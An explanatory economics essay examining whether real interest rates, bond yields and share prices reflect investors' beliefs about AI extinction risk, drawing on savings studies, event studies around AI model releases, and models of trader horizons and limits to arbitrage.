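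The same problem affects the bet that Chow and colleagues recommend to people who think the market is wrong. They estimate that if the market is wrong, investors could easily make $1 trillion in US government bonds alone, for example by betting that rates will rise. A sceptic about extinction risk can fairly make this challenge, but for someone who expects extinction, the bet pays only if other people become frightened enough, soon enough, to push rates up.

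### Limits on borrowing

The woman in the first example wanted to borrow $198,000 with only her future wages as security. Few banks would lend her that much. If she also has no savings to spend, then despite her fear she can only go on spending her income.

Chow and colleagues discuss a simple model by the economist Iván Werning in which nobody can borrow and people also face risks to their own incomes. The interest rate is

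r = δ + h + γg − k

where k reflects how much those risks make people want to save. The hazard still adds its full two points, provided everybody believes in it.

When people disagree about the hazard, its effect on interest rates depends on how freely they can borrow. Suppose 80% of people see a 2% hazard, the rest see none, and they are otherwise alike. With free borrowing, the rate would rise by about 1.6 percentage points, the average of their beliefs. If nobody could borrow, the rate would depend on the people most willing to save, because the others would already be saving as little as they could. It would not rise at all, since the unworried 20% would still hold bonds at the old rate. Real economies are less extreme, because worried people with savings can spend them or stop adding to them. But a worried majority without savings would barely affect the rate.

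### Saving because of AI

People who worry about AI also worry about outcomes other than extinction. Suppose a household thinks that in ten years AI will have left it either 50% richer or 30% poorer, with equal chances. On average, it expects to be 10% richer. With γ at 2, though, an extra dollar is worth 2.04 times as much in the bad outcome as it is today and 0.44 times as much in the good one, which averages 1.24. The household therefore wants to save more than if it expected no change. This lowers the ten-year rate it would accept by about 2.2 points a year, enough to offset the effect of a 2% annual extinction hazard.

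In Maresca's main model, people have a different reason to save. When AI arrives, it takes over all human work, and the wages go to whoever controls the AI. Each household's share of the AI's work depends on how much capital it owns at that moment, and a parameter λ sets how strongly. If λ is 1, a household with 10% more capital than average gets a share 10% larger than average. If λ is 4, its share is about 46% larger. If λ is 0, every household gets the same share, and the model reduces to Chow and colleagues' argument about growth.

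In Maresca's model, every household saves to get ahead of the others, but none succeeds because they are all identical. Maresca compares the result to a prisoner's dilemma. The households begin by saving around 80% of output, which pushes down the ordinary return on capital. Interest rates on bonds rise anyway, because capital now also brings a claim on the AI's future work. Households will hold bonds, which carry no such claim, only if they pay much more than before.

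| Forecast of AI's arrival | Bond | No race (λ = 0) | λ = 1 | λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster | 1 year | 3.05% | 9.85% | 10.87% |
| | 30 years | 7.21% | 12.22% | 13.29% |
| Metaculus, a forecasting website | 1 year | 3.07% | 16.34% | 18.51% |
| | 30 years | 5.66% | 12.47% | 15.44% |

Maresca leaves extinction out, so all of these increases come from hope of growth and fear of being left behind. He admits that the saving rates are extreme. I think a bigger weakness is that the result depends on bonds not counting as wealth when the AI's work is shared out. If they did count, people would want bonds for the same reason as capital. Bonds would then have to pay only about as much as capital, whose return falls as savings accumulate, so the same race to save could lower interest rates.

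In Maresca's 2026 model, the safe rate falls to near zero because households differ and the people who price safe bonds may miss out on the gains from AI. According to the abstract quoted by Marginal Revolution, the effect on bond yields is small and negative at every maturity, even if people adopt AI very quickly.

Chow and colleagues anticipated part of this. They argued that asset prices roughly reflect the wealth-weighted average investor, so even if only a small elite gets rich from AI, its wish to spend early should largely determine the interest rate. They also doubted that output could grow by 30% a year without benefiting nearly everybody. The disagreement is about which investors set the price of government bonds. If rich people have put everything into shares and cannot borrow much more, their wish to spend early does not affect bond prices.

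Rich people may not want to spend early. Andrews and Farboodi also describe a possible savings glut. Wealthy households save a larger share of their income, so if most of the gains from AI go to them, total saving rises and interest rates fall.

Extinction risk would still raise interest rates, because it would threaten rich and poor savers alike. A 2% annual risk would add about two percentage points to the rate, but nobody can observe what the rate would have been without that risk.

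### One number with several causes

The yield on an inflation-linked government bond combines all of these influences:

yield = δ + h + γg − saving out of worry + expected loss from default

On 31 March 2026, Halperin told the Mercatus Center podcast that the US thirty-year real rate was 2.75%, the highest in 20 or 25 years. The table gives five explanations of that rate, with invented but reasonable numbers. All figures except those in the last column are in percentage points a year.

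| What investors have in mind | Time preference | Extinction hazard | Growth | Saving out of worry | Default | Chance of extinction in 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary growth | 1.00 | 0 | 1.75 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Impatience | 2.25 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Doubts about repayment | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.75 | 0% |
| Fear of extinction | 0.75 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 36% |
| Fear of extinction and of a depression | 1.00 | 3.00 | 2.10 | −3.35 | 0 | 59% |

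With the earlier figures and γ at 4, a 0.5% yearly chance of a disaster that destroys 40% of consumption is enough to produce the result in the last row.

Changes in the rate are just as ambiguous. Bond yields have tended to fall around the release of new AI models. In Andrews and Farboodi's simple model, the average fall could mean either that investors cut their forecast of yearly growth by 0.049 percentage points or that they cut their estimate of the yearly chance of extinction or a post-scarcity society by 0.098 points. The second figure is twice the first because the model's γ is 2.

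Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, offer a third reading, in which good news about AI makes the US government more likely to pay its debts. Default risk also makes the historical record harder to interpret. One long series of real interest rates rises sharply during the Napoleonic Wars, and Chow and colleagues suspect that lenders were worried about repayment. In their own comparison across countries, they subtract an estimate of default risk based on the price of default insurance.

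Interest rates also respond to influences unrelated to AI, such as ageing populations and longer retirements. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) report that Federal Reserve governor Miran argued that tariffs and other recent fiscal policies were strongly pushing down the natural rate of interest, the real rate that neither speeds up nor slows down the economy. Federal Reserve policymakers have also debated how AI will affect the natural rate.

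Changes in investment help to separate some of these causes. A company deciding whether to borrow for a new data centre can ignore extinction, which would wipe out both the data centre's earnings and the debt. Fear of extinction therefore reduces the supply of savings without reducing companies' wish to borrow, so interest rates should rise while investment falls. In March 2026, however, Halperin described companies borrowing heavily to build data centres. Meta alone had issued a bond of about $27 billion, and he thought such borrowing was probably already raising rates. A rise in rates during an investment boom like this is poor evidence that people fear extinction.

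A low interest rate can put a ceiling on the yearly risk of extinction, though not a very low one. If time preference and growth cannot be negative, and nobody saves out of worry, a rate of 2.75% allows a risk of at most 2.75% a year, or 56% over thirty years. If time preference and growth each account for one point of the rate, the ceiling falls to 0.75% a year, or 20% over thirty years. But if people also save because of a 0.15% yearly chance of the 40% disaster, the ceiling rises to about 1.75% a year, or 41% over thirty years.

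An estimated 10% chance of extinction within thirty years is below all of these ceilings, so a rate of 2.75% does not contradict it. If people believed there was a 50% chance of extinction within ten years, the ten-year rate would be about seven percentage points higher. That is hard to reconcile with real rates this low, unless people were ignoring their beliefs or saving heavily for some other reason.

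## Evidence from savings, mortality beliefs and bond yields

Fear of extinction raises interest rates only if people act on it by saving less. No population has ever expected extinction, but for several decades many people expected a nuclear war, and economists have checked whether they saved less because of it. In a Gallup poll at the end of 1983, 52% of Americans said there was at least a 50% chance of a world war within ten years. *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* (Russett and Slemrod, 1992) reports that this share had dropped to 29% by 1989.

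### Fear of nuclear war and saving

Economists often explain a country's saving with equations that include variables such as income and wealth. Slemrod (1986), in *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War*, added the perceived threat of nuclear war to an equation of this kind for the postwar United States. He tried several measures of the threat, including the Doomsday Clock, which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* moves closer to midnight when it thinks the danger has grown, and found that Americans saved less when the danger seemed greater. Russett and colleagues (1994), in *Did Americans Expectations of Nuclear-War Reduce Their Savings*, combined the clock with a new series of opinion polls and found that expectations of war significantly reduced US saving in much of the period from 1948 to 1993.

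This evidence is weaker than it sounds because forty-five years contain only a few large swings in fear, and other things changed at the same time. When fear was high in the early 1980s, the United States also had a deep recession and very high interest rates. Fear fell by nearly half between 1983 and 1989, yet households saved a smaller share of their income in 1989 than in 1983. The Doomsday Clock is also a crude measure, since it stood at seven minutes to midnight throughout the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

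Slemrod also compared 19 rich countries in the 1980s. Chow and colleagues report that countries whose people thought nuclear war more likely tended to save less, but call the result only suggestive. With 19 countries, a correlation has to be stronger than about −0.46 (−1 is a perfect negative relationship) to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Countries also differ in their pensions, growth and age structure, all of which affect saving.

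The study of individuals avoids some of these problems. Russett and Slemrod used telephone surveys of 431 respondents from April and October 1990. Respondents who thought nuclear war more likely were less likely to be adding to their savings rather than running them down. They were also more likely to have cut their saving, and they planned to save less relative to what they were already saving. These differences remained after Russett and Slemrod controlled for many demographic, economic and psychological characteristics.

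Still, a household with money troubles may take a gloomier view of everything, including war. The timing was also awkward, because a US recession began and Iraq invaded Kuwait between the two surveys. (In their 2023 draft, Chow and colleagues describe the Cold War findings backwards, as if greater fear went with more saving.)

A nuclear war would probably have left survivors, and in Barro's model, people who expect to survive a disaster but end up poor want to save more. So Americans who saved less because they feared war presumably expected to die or to lose their savings. The data cannot separate these two beliefs, and only expecting to die resembles a fear of extinction.

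People also seem to have acted as if the danger were much smaller than they reported. A 50% chance of war within ten years is a hazard rate of 6.9% a year. The woman who raised her spending from $50,000 a year to about $72,600 over a 2% annual risk of extinction would raise it to about $148,000 over a 6.9% risk. Higher interest rates and limits on borrowing would prevent most of this increase, and many of the people Gallup asked must have expected to survive a world war. Even so, US households as a group were saving in 1983. People who tell a survey that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone may likewise spend and save as if the chance were much lower.

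### People who expect to die early

Personal risks of death are easier to study because researchers can compare people who face a risk with similar people who do not. Chow and colleagues review several such studies.

Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013) studied people with the gene for Huntington's disease, an inherited brain disorder that reduces life expectancy to around 60. Those who learned earlier that they carried the gene were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. A degree resembles a long-term bond because it costs money now and pays off over decades. But Huntington's also leaves people unable to work for years before it kills them, so a degree would be worth less to them even if they lived to 80. Some people may also find out early because they fall ill early, which makes studying harder.

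Two studies from Malawi examine what people do when they expect to live longer. Baranov and Kohler (2018) compared places that a new AIDS treatment reached at different times. People saved more and spent more on education where they could expect to live longer. In an experiment by Ciancio and colleagues (2020), people who had been too pessimistic about how long they would live invested more in farming and livestock after receiving accurate information. The experiment is the cleanest evidence that beliefs alone can change saving, because the information did not make anybody healthier.

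Jayachandran and Lleras-Muney (2009) studied Sri Lanka between 1946 and 1953, when deaths in childbirth fell sharply. They found that each extra year of life expectancy raised years of education by 3%. In the United States, Heimer, Myrseth and Schoenle (2019) found that people who were pessimistic about their own survival saved a smaller share of their income, even after controlling for risk attitudes, cognitive ability and socioeconomic background. Of these studies, theirs is the closest to ordinary financial saving, but it shows only a correlation.

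Most of these dangers are much larger than the extinction risk that a typical worried person imagines. A 20-year-old who would otherwise live to 80 and sees a 10% chance of extinction spread over the next thirty years expects to lose about four and a half years of life, compared with about twenty for somebody with the Huntington's gene. If the effect on college were proportional to the years lost, which no study in the review tests, it would shrink from 30 percentage points to about 7.

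### Why a shared risk is different

A shared risk of early death moves interest rates because everybody wants to borrow at once, whereas one person who expects to die early can borrow from others without affecting rates. The two kinds of risk probably also affect each person's saving differently.

Studies of illness may understate how much a shared danger such as extinction would reduce saving, partly because people save for their heirs. A parent with a serious illness may save more to leave something to her children. Extinction would kill the children too, so it would give her no such reason to save.

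Annuities are another reason that the risk of dying need not make people spend their savings sooner. An annuity pays its owner an income for life, and the insurer can offer a better return because it keeps the money of those who die. Suppose 1,000 people each put $1,000 into a fund for a year at zero interest, and each has an independent 2% chance of dying. About 20 die, and the 980 survivors share $1 million, so they get about $1,020 each. The extra return exactly offsets each person's risk of dying before collecting, so that risk gives them no reason to spend the money sooner.

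If the 2% is a chance that everybody dies together, the fund cannot pay survivors extra from the shares of people who died. Either all 1,000 people survive and receive $1,000 each, or nobody does. In practice few people buy annuities, so the difference between individual and shared mortality risk is smaller than in theory.

Social norms probably work in the opposite direction. When somebody learns she has a fatal illness, her doctor confirms it, and her family and friends expect her to change her plans. Somebody who wants to stop paying into her pension because of AI gets no such support, since her employer keeps deducting contributions and her friends keep buying houses. People may therefore respond less to a shared danger than to an equally large personal one, at least until many others start to respond.

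### How strongly interest rates respond to expected growth

Researchers cannot run an experiment like the one in Malawi on a whole economy's fear of extinction, but Chow and colleagues could test the other half of their theory, that expected growth raises real interest rates. They used ten-year forecasts by professional economists covering 89 countries and compared changes in expected growth with changes in real interest rates. When expected growth rose by one percentage point, the real rate rose by 0.2 to 1 points, with an average of 0.53.

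In the formula for the interest rate, that number is γ, and it is much lower than the 2 used in most of the earlier examples. With γ at 0.53, growth of 30% a year would still add about 16 percentage points to the real rate, which would be unmistakable. Smaller changes are much harder to see, because changes in growth forecasts explained at most 10% of the variation in interest rates. The rest came from influences that the regressions did not include, so the effect of a modest fear of extinction could easily go unnoticed.

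### Bond yields around new AI models

Andrews and Farboodi tested whether AI news affects US government bond yields. They listed 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. They tracked yields on ordinary bonds (Treasuries) and inflation-linked bonds (TIPS) for thirty trading days, about six weeks, before and after each release.

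Yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The decline began 10 to 15 days before the release, which is plausible because outside experts had early access to some of the models.

Sixteen of the 30 releases came in 2025, so many of the periods overlap. Andrews and Farboodi used a regression to divide each day's change in yields among the releases close to it. They then tested whether yields would have fallen as much around any 30 dates. In one test, they drew 5,000 random sets of dates, with as many in each calendar year as in the real list, and counted how often the change was as large. In the other, they kept the release dates and shifted the series of yields forwards and backwards by up to 199 trading days. This test still works if companies time their releases in response to each other, but it has to leave out every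 release after 7 July 2025.

Andrews and Farboodi also separated good news about AI progress from bad, using a Metaculus forecast of when the first general AI system will arrive. The median forecast moved earlier around the time of 17 releases and later around the time of 13. The p-values in the table are the chance of seeing a movement in yields at least as large as the one observed if releases had no effect. They are adjusted for testing many maturities at once.

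| Releases | Random dates, 15 days either side | Random dates, 30 days either side | Shifted yields, 15 days either side | Shifted yields, 30 days either side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| Forecast moved earlier | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| Forecast moved later | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The evidence is fairly good for the shorter period and weak for the longer one. Nearly all of the decline in yields comes from releases that made forecasters expect general AI sooner. OpenAI and Anthropic both released models four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, but one or two unusual weeks do not explain the decline. When Andrews and Farboodi dropped any one, two or three dates, yields still fell around the good-news releases, though some combinations made the result statistically insignificant.

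If good news about AI had mainly made investors more afraid of extinction, yields should have risen. Yields fell instead, which could mean that investors became less afraid of extinction or less hopeful of a post-scarcity society.

To test whether a change in the chance of a world without any use for money could be the whole explanation, Andrews and Farboodi compared the prices of a Treasury and a TIPS due on the same date. If only that chance changes, the ratio of the Treasury price to the TIPS price stays the same. For example, if the yields on a twenty-year Treasury and a twenty-year TIPS both fall by 0.1 percentage points, both prices rise by about 2% and the ratio does not change. If the TIPS yield instead falls by only 0.06 points, the ratio rises by about 0.8%.

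In the data, the ratio hardly moved for short maturities and rose for long ones. The rise was marginally significant from nine years onwards and more significant at longer maturities. So something else must have changed, and Andrews and Farboodi suggest that investors came to expect less inflation in the long run. The ratio might also have risen because investors wanted bonds they could sell quickly. Treasuries are easier to sell than TIPS, so this demand would have pushed up Treasury prices more. The test cannot show how much of the fall in yields, if any, came from beliefs about extinction.

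The size of the fall is another reason to doubt that extinction explains it. The 0.098-point drop per release in the yearly chance of an extreme outcome adds up to 2.93 points over 30 releases. Investors must therefore have started with a yearly chance of at least 2.93%, which implies at least a 25% chance within ten years and 58% within thirty. But the US ten-year real rate was only 1.6% at the end of 2022, according to Chow and colleagues. A yearly chance of extinction that high would have kept the rate above 1.6% unless people were also saving heavily for some other reason.

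Lower expected growth has a similar problem. With the model's γ of 2, investors would have had to cut their forecast of yearly growth by a total of 1.47 percentage points. With the γ of 0.53 that Chow and colleagues estimated, the cut would have been about 5.5 points, more than the US economy normally grows in a year.

Andrews and Farboodi also find these numbers surprisingly large, and their data help test two of the rival explanations. They found no clear movement in the S&P 500 or in the shares of the chip company Nvidia around the releases. This is some evidence against the savings glut explanation, which starts from shareholders getting richer. If Kung and colleagues are right that AI makes US government debt safer, insurance against a US default should have become cheaper, but the cost of five-year contracts showed no consistent change. This is only moderate evidence against their explanation,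 because these contracts are a poor guide to a default severe enough to ruin their sellers. Andrews and Farboodi do not comparably test Maresca's explanation, in which the people who price safe bonds miss out on the gains from AI.

If AI news makes companies borrow more, yields should have risen around the releases. They did not, though borrowing could still raise them gradually.

None of these theories explains why yields did not rise around the 13 releases that made forecasters expect general AI later. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that even these releases were not really bad news. They looked at another Metaculus question, on whether AI will reach human-level intelligence before 2040. The forecast probability rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around those 13 releases and 1.3 points around the other 17. Most of that difference comes from 2022 and 2023, because the forecast stayed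 above 95% from late 2023.

Daniel Björkegren, building on an earlier version of the paper, found that yields rose around releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download. A complete explanation would have to account for these rises as well as the declines. By March 2026, the thirty-year real rate was at its highest in at least 20 years, so other news must have outweighed the declines.

### The extinction alarm of September 2026

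Model releases mainly show investors what AI can do, but in September 2026 investors heard a great deal about its dangers. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew over 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed him and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. On Saturday 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in developing the most advanced models. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly supported the call.

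A 10% chance over ten years is a hazard rate of about 1.05% a year. If every investor had moved from seeing no danger to believing Hubinger's figure, the ten-year real rate should have risen by about 1.05 percentage points, and the share that costs $100 and pays $4 a year should have fallen by about $8, even if the danger disappeared after ten years.

Share prices fell much less than that. On Monday 14 September, the S&P 500 lost 0.5%, according to The Wall Street Journal's *AI Leaders Are Calling for a Slowdown*. If fear of extinction had caused the whole loss, investors would have raised their estimated probability of extinction within ten years by about 0.6 percentage points.

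An index of chip companies fell 5.9%, while Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta each gained 2% or more. This pattern suggests that investors were thinking about a slowdown in AI development, which would hurt companies that sell chips and save money for those that buy them. A greater fear of extinction should have lowered both groups' share prices, because extinction would end Microsoft's profits as surely as a chip maker's.

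The losses were also brief. The Business Times' *AI whiplash jolts stocks as sentiment lurches from fear to greed* reports that the technology-heavy Nasdaq 100 lost 1.5%, or more than $600 billion, over 14 and 15 September. The following week, enthusiasm about Meta's AI assistant, Muse, helped push the index to its first record since early June, and by the end of that week it had gained $3 trillion from its low.

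Bond yields would be a better test, since fear of extinction should raise them whatever happens to particular companies. Interest rates were rising. Mulvey and Wong (2026), in *Stocks hit records as AI optimism grows*, a report for the US broadcaster NPR, contrasted record share prices with bond yields that might point to a different outlook. The Business Times described interest rates as "soaring", but listed this as a separate worry from AI safety, because higher rates make AI development more expensive. Real rates were already high in March, well before the alarm, so a rise in September cannot be attributed to fear of extinction without a comparison like Andrews and Farboodi's, which needs many such alarms.

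Investors may have disbelieved the warnings, but the estimates were also already known to anyone who followed AI. Axios points out that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, had put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%, and that Musk had put it as high as 20%. In an efficient market, repeating a known opinion should not move prices. The new information that weekend was that the heads of leading AI companies wanted to slow down, and chip shares fell on the next trading day.

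## Investors who will not live to see the event

US share prices fell only half a percent in September 2026, after well-known people in AI warned of extinction within ten years. One common explanation for the small drop is that investors do not look that far ahead. A trader may expect to change jobs in two years, and a retired couple may expect to die before anything terrible happens. This explanation differs from the objection that nobody can collect on a bet after extinction, though people often confuse the two. An investor who expects to die before a disaster can first sell her assets to a buyer who will care about it, but after extinction there are no buyers.

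### How a loss in year 50 lowers today's price

Economists' standard reply to the point about short lives is that even a very short-term trader should act as if she cared about everything a share will ever pay. If she plans to sell the share in five minutes, she cares about its price then. That price depends on what the next owner expects to get for it five minutes later, and so on until the share makes its last payment. *Herd on the Street* (Froot, Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) sets out this reasoning and then argues against it.

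Suppose a company owns a single farm on the coast. Each share pays $4 a year, and investors want a 4% return, so a share would be worth $100 if the farm lasted forever. But everybody knows the sea will cover the farm in fifty years. The flood will hurt nobody, but it will make the shares worthless. Clara buys a share today and sells it to David in year 20. David sells it to Emma in year 40, and she keeps it until the flood. Neither Clara nor David expects to be alive in year 50.

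Today's price depends on what Emma will pay David in year 40. She will collect ten dividends, which will be worth $32.44 to her then, so she will pay him that much. From that, David can work out what to pay Clara, and Clara can work out what to pay today.

| Owner | Years | Value of dividends when buying | Value of resale when buying | Price paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emma | 40 to 50 | $32.44 | $0 | $32.44 |
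| David | 20 to 40 | $54.36 | $14.81 | $69.17 |
| Clara | 0 to 20 | $54.36 | $31.57 | $85.93 |

Clara pays $14 less than she would for a farm that lasted forever, although the flood will come long after her death. She only needs to consider how the flood will affect David's offer. If the flood had a 10% chance of happening, the discount would be $1.40.

The result depends on every buyer in the chain. If David will not believe in the flood, he will pay $100 in year 20, so Clara can pay $100 today even if she is certain that the flood is coming. If she thinks there is an even chance that he will believe in it, she pays about $93. David would also pay $100 if he believed in the flood but expected Emma to doubt it. The price falls only when an owner expects to be unable to sell to someone who doubts the flood, so disbelief delays the fall in price that would signal it.

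Now suppose nobody can resell the share, and it expires when its owner dies. If Clara expects to live for twenty years, she pays $54.36 for her own dividends. That is far below $85.93, but she would pay the same if the farm were going to last forever, so the price contains no information about the flood.

The final case replaces the flood with human extinction in year 50 and keeps the 4% return for simplicity. Nobody will be there to buy the share from Emma, but she never expected to sell it, so she still pays $32.44 and Clara still pays $85.93. If extinction came in year 40 instead, before Emma could buy, David would have no one to sell to, which would lower the price Clara pays today to $79.17.

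A bet on the event works differently. Suppose a contract pays $100 in year 50 if the farm has become worthless. If the cause is a flood, Emma pays $67.56 for the contract in year 40, David pays $30.83 in year 20 and Clara pays $14.07 today. Clara and David will both be dead when it pays, but they lose nothing because they can sell it first. If the cause is extinction, Emma pays nothing for the contract because she could never collect, so David and Clara pay nothing either.

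### Children and annuities

An investor who cannot sell an asset may still be able to bequeath it. If Clara cares about her daughter's money as much as her own, she will pay $85.93 for a share she can bequeath but not sell. If she values a dollar for her daughter at 50 cents, she will pay $70.15 with the flood and $77.18 without it. The flood then lowers the price she will pay by about $7 instead of $14.

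Barro used the same idea in a 1974 paper about government debt. If a government borrows to cut taxes, parents who care about their children will save the tax cut, because the children will have to repay the debt. A family linked by bequests in this way plans as though it will live forever, but parents also have no reason to leave bequests if their children will die when they do.

Blanchard (1985), in *Debt, Deficits and Finite Horizons*, built a model without bequests, in which everybody faces the same constant chance of death. In this model, as Johns Hopkins University's *The Blanchard (1985) Model of Perpetual Youth* explains, somebody who has lived for a thousand years is no more likely to die next year than somebody born yesterday. People put their savings into annuities, so the risk of death gives them no reason to spend sooner. New people are born as others die, and they start with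 no savings. If the economy is not growing and γ is 1, the interest rate is

r = δ + m(m + δ) × (wealth ÷ yearly consumption)

where m is each person's yearly chance of death. With m at 2%, time preference δ at 1% and wealth equal to five years of consumption, mortality adds 0.3 percentage points to the interest rate. A 2% yearly chance of extinction would add two whole points.

Even the 0.3 points come from the newborns, not from fear of death. People without savings constantly replace rich old people who die, so total wealth can stay level only if each living person keeps adding to her savings, which she will do only if the interest rate is above her time preference. In this model, only 37% of the people alive today will still be alive in fifty years and 2% in two hundred, but a share's price includes the dividends paid at both dates.

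Chow and colleagues include a model in which everybody lives for just two periods. With γ at 1, an extra point of expected growth still raises the interest rate by one point. In theory, then, short lives neither delay nor erase the signal of a distant danger. A direct test needs an asset that pays nothing until today's buyers are dead, such as the right to own a building once a very long lease ends.

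### Traders who wait for other traders

Clara's price depended on David knowing about the flood. In a real market only a few traders may know about a danger, and none of them can be sure that another informed trader will turn up in time. *Arbitrage Chains* (Dow and Gorton, 1994) models this problem. Each period, a trader with a limited horizon may learn about a distant event. He acts on good news only if another informed trader is likely to push the price up before he has to sell. That trader depends on the next one in the same way, and so on until the event. Dow and Gorton find that informed traders don't act on what they know until the event is close enough.

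Suppose a share will lose $10 of its value on a known date, and an informed trader can bet against it for one year at a time. There is a 60% chance that another informed trader will arrive in the following year. Any informed trader who bets moves the price by only half of his expected gain, because other people cannot tell whether his order is informed. Assume that he trades at the price before his order moves it.

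A trader who bets in the final year gains the full $10, and his order moves the price by $5. A trader who bets a year earlier gains that $5 only if the final-year trader appears, so his expected gain is $3. The expected gain shrinks by the same proportion for each additional year before the final one.

| Years before the loss | Expected gain if the loss is $10 | Expected gain if the loss is $100 |
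|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10.00 | $100.00 |
| 2 | $3.00 | $30.00 |
| 3 | $0.90 | $9.00 |
| 4 | $0.27 | $2.70 |
| 5 | $0.08 | $0.81 |

If the bet costs $1 a year to hold, nobody bets on the smaller loss more than two years ahead. A loss ten times as large adds only two more years of warning. If markets keep working after the disaster, informed traders still bet on it, but late. In an extinction, the trader in the final year is never paid, so informed traders have no reason to bet at any date, unless ordinary investors become frightened while there is still time to trade.

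Froot and colleagues describe a different problem, in which traders never look for the information. They quote a foreign-exchange trader who says, "I can't afford to be five steps ahead of everybody else in the market." John Maynard Keynes made a similar point in 1936, when he compared professional investors to beauty contest judges who vote for whichever face they expect the other judges to choose.

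In the model, a share's value has two parts, a and b. For example, a could be next year's profits and b the damage that AI will do to the company in fifteen years. Each trader can study only one part. Half of the traders' orders go through early and half later, and then all the traders close their positions. The share's true value may become public before then.

If the true value always comes out in time, traders prefer to study whichever part, a or b, the others have neglected, because its value is not yet in the price. Half end up studying each part, which makes prices as informative as possible. If the truth never comes out in time, a trader profits only when others later trade on the same information and move the price further. The only trader studying b would earn nothing, so all the traders study the same part. In an example with 20 traders and two equally useful parts, a 25% chance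 that the truth comes out in time is enough to produce an even split, but with a 5% chance most of the traders study the same part.

When the chance is only 0.5%, most traders may even study a worthless number that has nothing to do with the company, as long as enough others do the same. At 1.5%, nobody studies it.

Prices in this market follow a random walk, so nobody can use public information to predict them. The market would pass the usual tests for efficiency, and those tests therefore cannot rule out that traders are ignoring a danger.

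Prices may reflect a danger late or never, depending on how it becomes public. If traders ignore the damage that AI will do to a company's profits, the share price will still fall when the profits eventually do. Froot and colleagues also point out that the problem disappears if the first traders are sure to sell to a new group of informed traders who will hold the share until the end. Extinction would end trading as soon as it became public, so a lone expert on it could profit only if other traders took up the subject first. They could do so, but might then study rumours about extinction as eagerly as evidence.

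Jann (2015) models a market where prices do not reflect news for some time and then suddenly adjust. Informed traders have to show results soon, so they trade only if they expect prices to adjust quickly. A change in what traders think other traders know can move the price, even if nobody learns anything new about the asset. By this reasoning, publicly repeating well-known estimates of extinction risk could have moved prices in September 2026, but prices fell only slightly afterwards, which suggests that no such shift happened.

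### Managers who have to show results

Most professional traders bet with other people's money. *The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) examines what happens when clients judge traders by recent returns. Arbitrageurs, who bet that wrong prices will be corrected, understand their market, but their clients do not. When a bet loses money, the clients cannot tell whether the trader was unlucky or incompetent, so they reasonably withdraw some of their money.

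In their numerical example (with its units converted to millions of dollars), an asset is worth $100 million, but pessimistic investors would push its price down to $70 million. Arbitrageurs invest all $20 million they manage in it, which raises the price to $90 million. The other investors then become even more pessimistic, and the price falls again. Clients withdraw 20 cents for every dollar the arbitrageurs lose, which leaves the arbitrageurs with $16.4 million and forces them to sell some of the asset. The price falls to $76.4 million, whereas it would have been $80 million if clients had topped the funds back up to $20 million. Anyone who bought at $76.4 million would earn 31% once the asset's true value became known, but the arbitrageurs, who know this, don't have the money to buy more.

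The example concerns a price that is too low, but the same thing can happen to a manager who bets against a price that is too high. Suppose he thinks markets are ignoring a danger, and his bet loses 2% a year until other investors change their minds, when it gains 40%. If the chance of that happening is 15% each year, his average return is 4.3% a year. But there is a 61% chance that he will lose money three years in a row, and many clients will not wait that long.

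The way fund managers are paid shortens their horizons further. Shleifer and Vishny report that most managers of pension and mutual funds earn a percentage of the money they manage and rarely get a share of the profits, so they lose income when clients leave. Froot and colleagues add that a promise of gains ten years from now would hardly justify a high salary today. Hedge fund managers usually receive a large share of their profits, but their clients can leave too. A fund set up to bet on AI catastrophe would be young, and young funds probably lose clients fastest because they have no established reputation.

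Luck can make it hard to tell whether such a manager is right. Chow and colleagues report that the US thirty-year real interest rate rose by two percentage points during 2022. That would have cut the price of a long-term bond by very roughly 40%, so anyone who had bet against such bonds because of AI would have appeared to be right. Chow and colleagues think that inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy were much more plausible causes than AI. The same bet would have looked like a mistake in a year when rates fell.

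*A Price Is A Social Thing* (Beunza, Hardie and MacKenzie) notes that arbitrageurs often have to persuade the people who supply their capital that early losses are temporary. A manager who bets that two similar bonds will return to the same price can point to the last time they did, but one who bets on an unprecedented disaster has no earlier case to show.

There is evidence that informed traders can overcome these limits. *How Constraining Are Limits to Arbitrage?* (2014) examines small investors who put a lot of effort into finding overvalued companies, bet against them and made money. It attributes their success to publishing their findings, which led shareholders to sell. That works for accounting fraud because a shareholder can check an invoice or visit an empty factory. Warnings about AI catastrophe contain less that a sceptical investor can check.

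Impatient clients delay the market's warning of a danger that leaves survivors. In Shleifer and Vishny's model, the arbitrageurs are eventually proved right because everybody learns the asset's true value in the third period. Extinction would leave nobody to learn it, so a manager who bets on extinction and loses 2% a year looks the same to his clients as a bad manager until the day it happens.

### A danger only a few years away

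The share in the coastal farm also shows why traders may neglect a distant loss but not a near one. Suppose most investors don't believe the flood will come, so the share costs $100. Fiona believes it will, so she borrows a share, sells it, and puts up $50 of her own money as a deposit. The $100 from the sale earns $4 a year in interest, which covers the dividends she owes the lender. When the sea arrives, she returns a worthless share and keeps the $100.

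If the deposit also earns 4%, her total return is about 4.5% a year if the flood comes in year 50 and 26% a year if it comes in year 5. Hardly anybody would risk a rising share price for fifty years to earn an extra half a percentage point a year. Many more traders would take the five-year bet, and their selling would push the price down.

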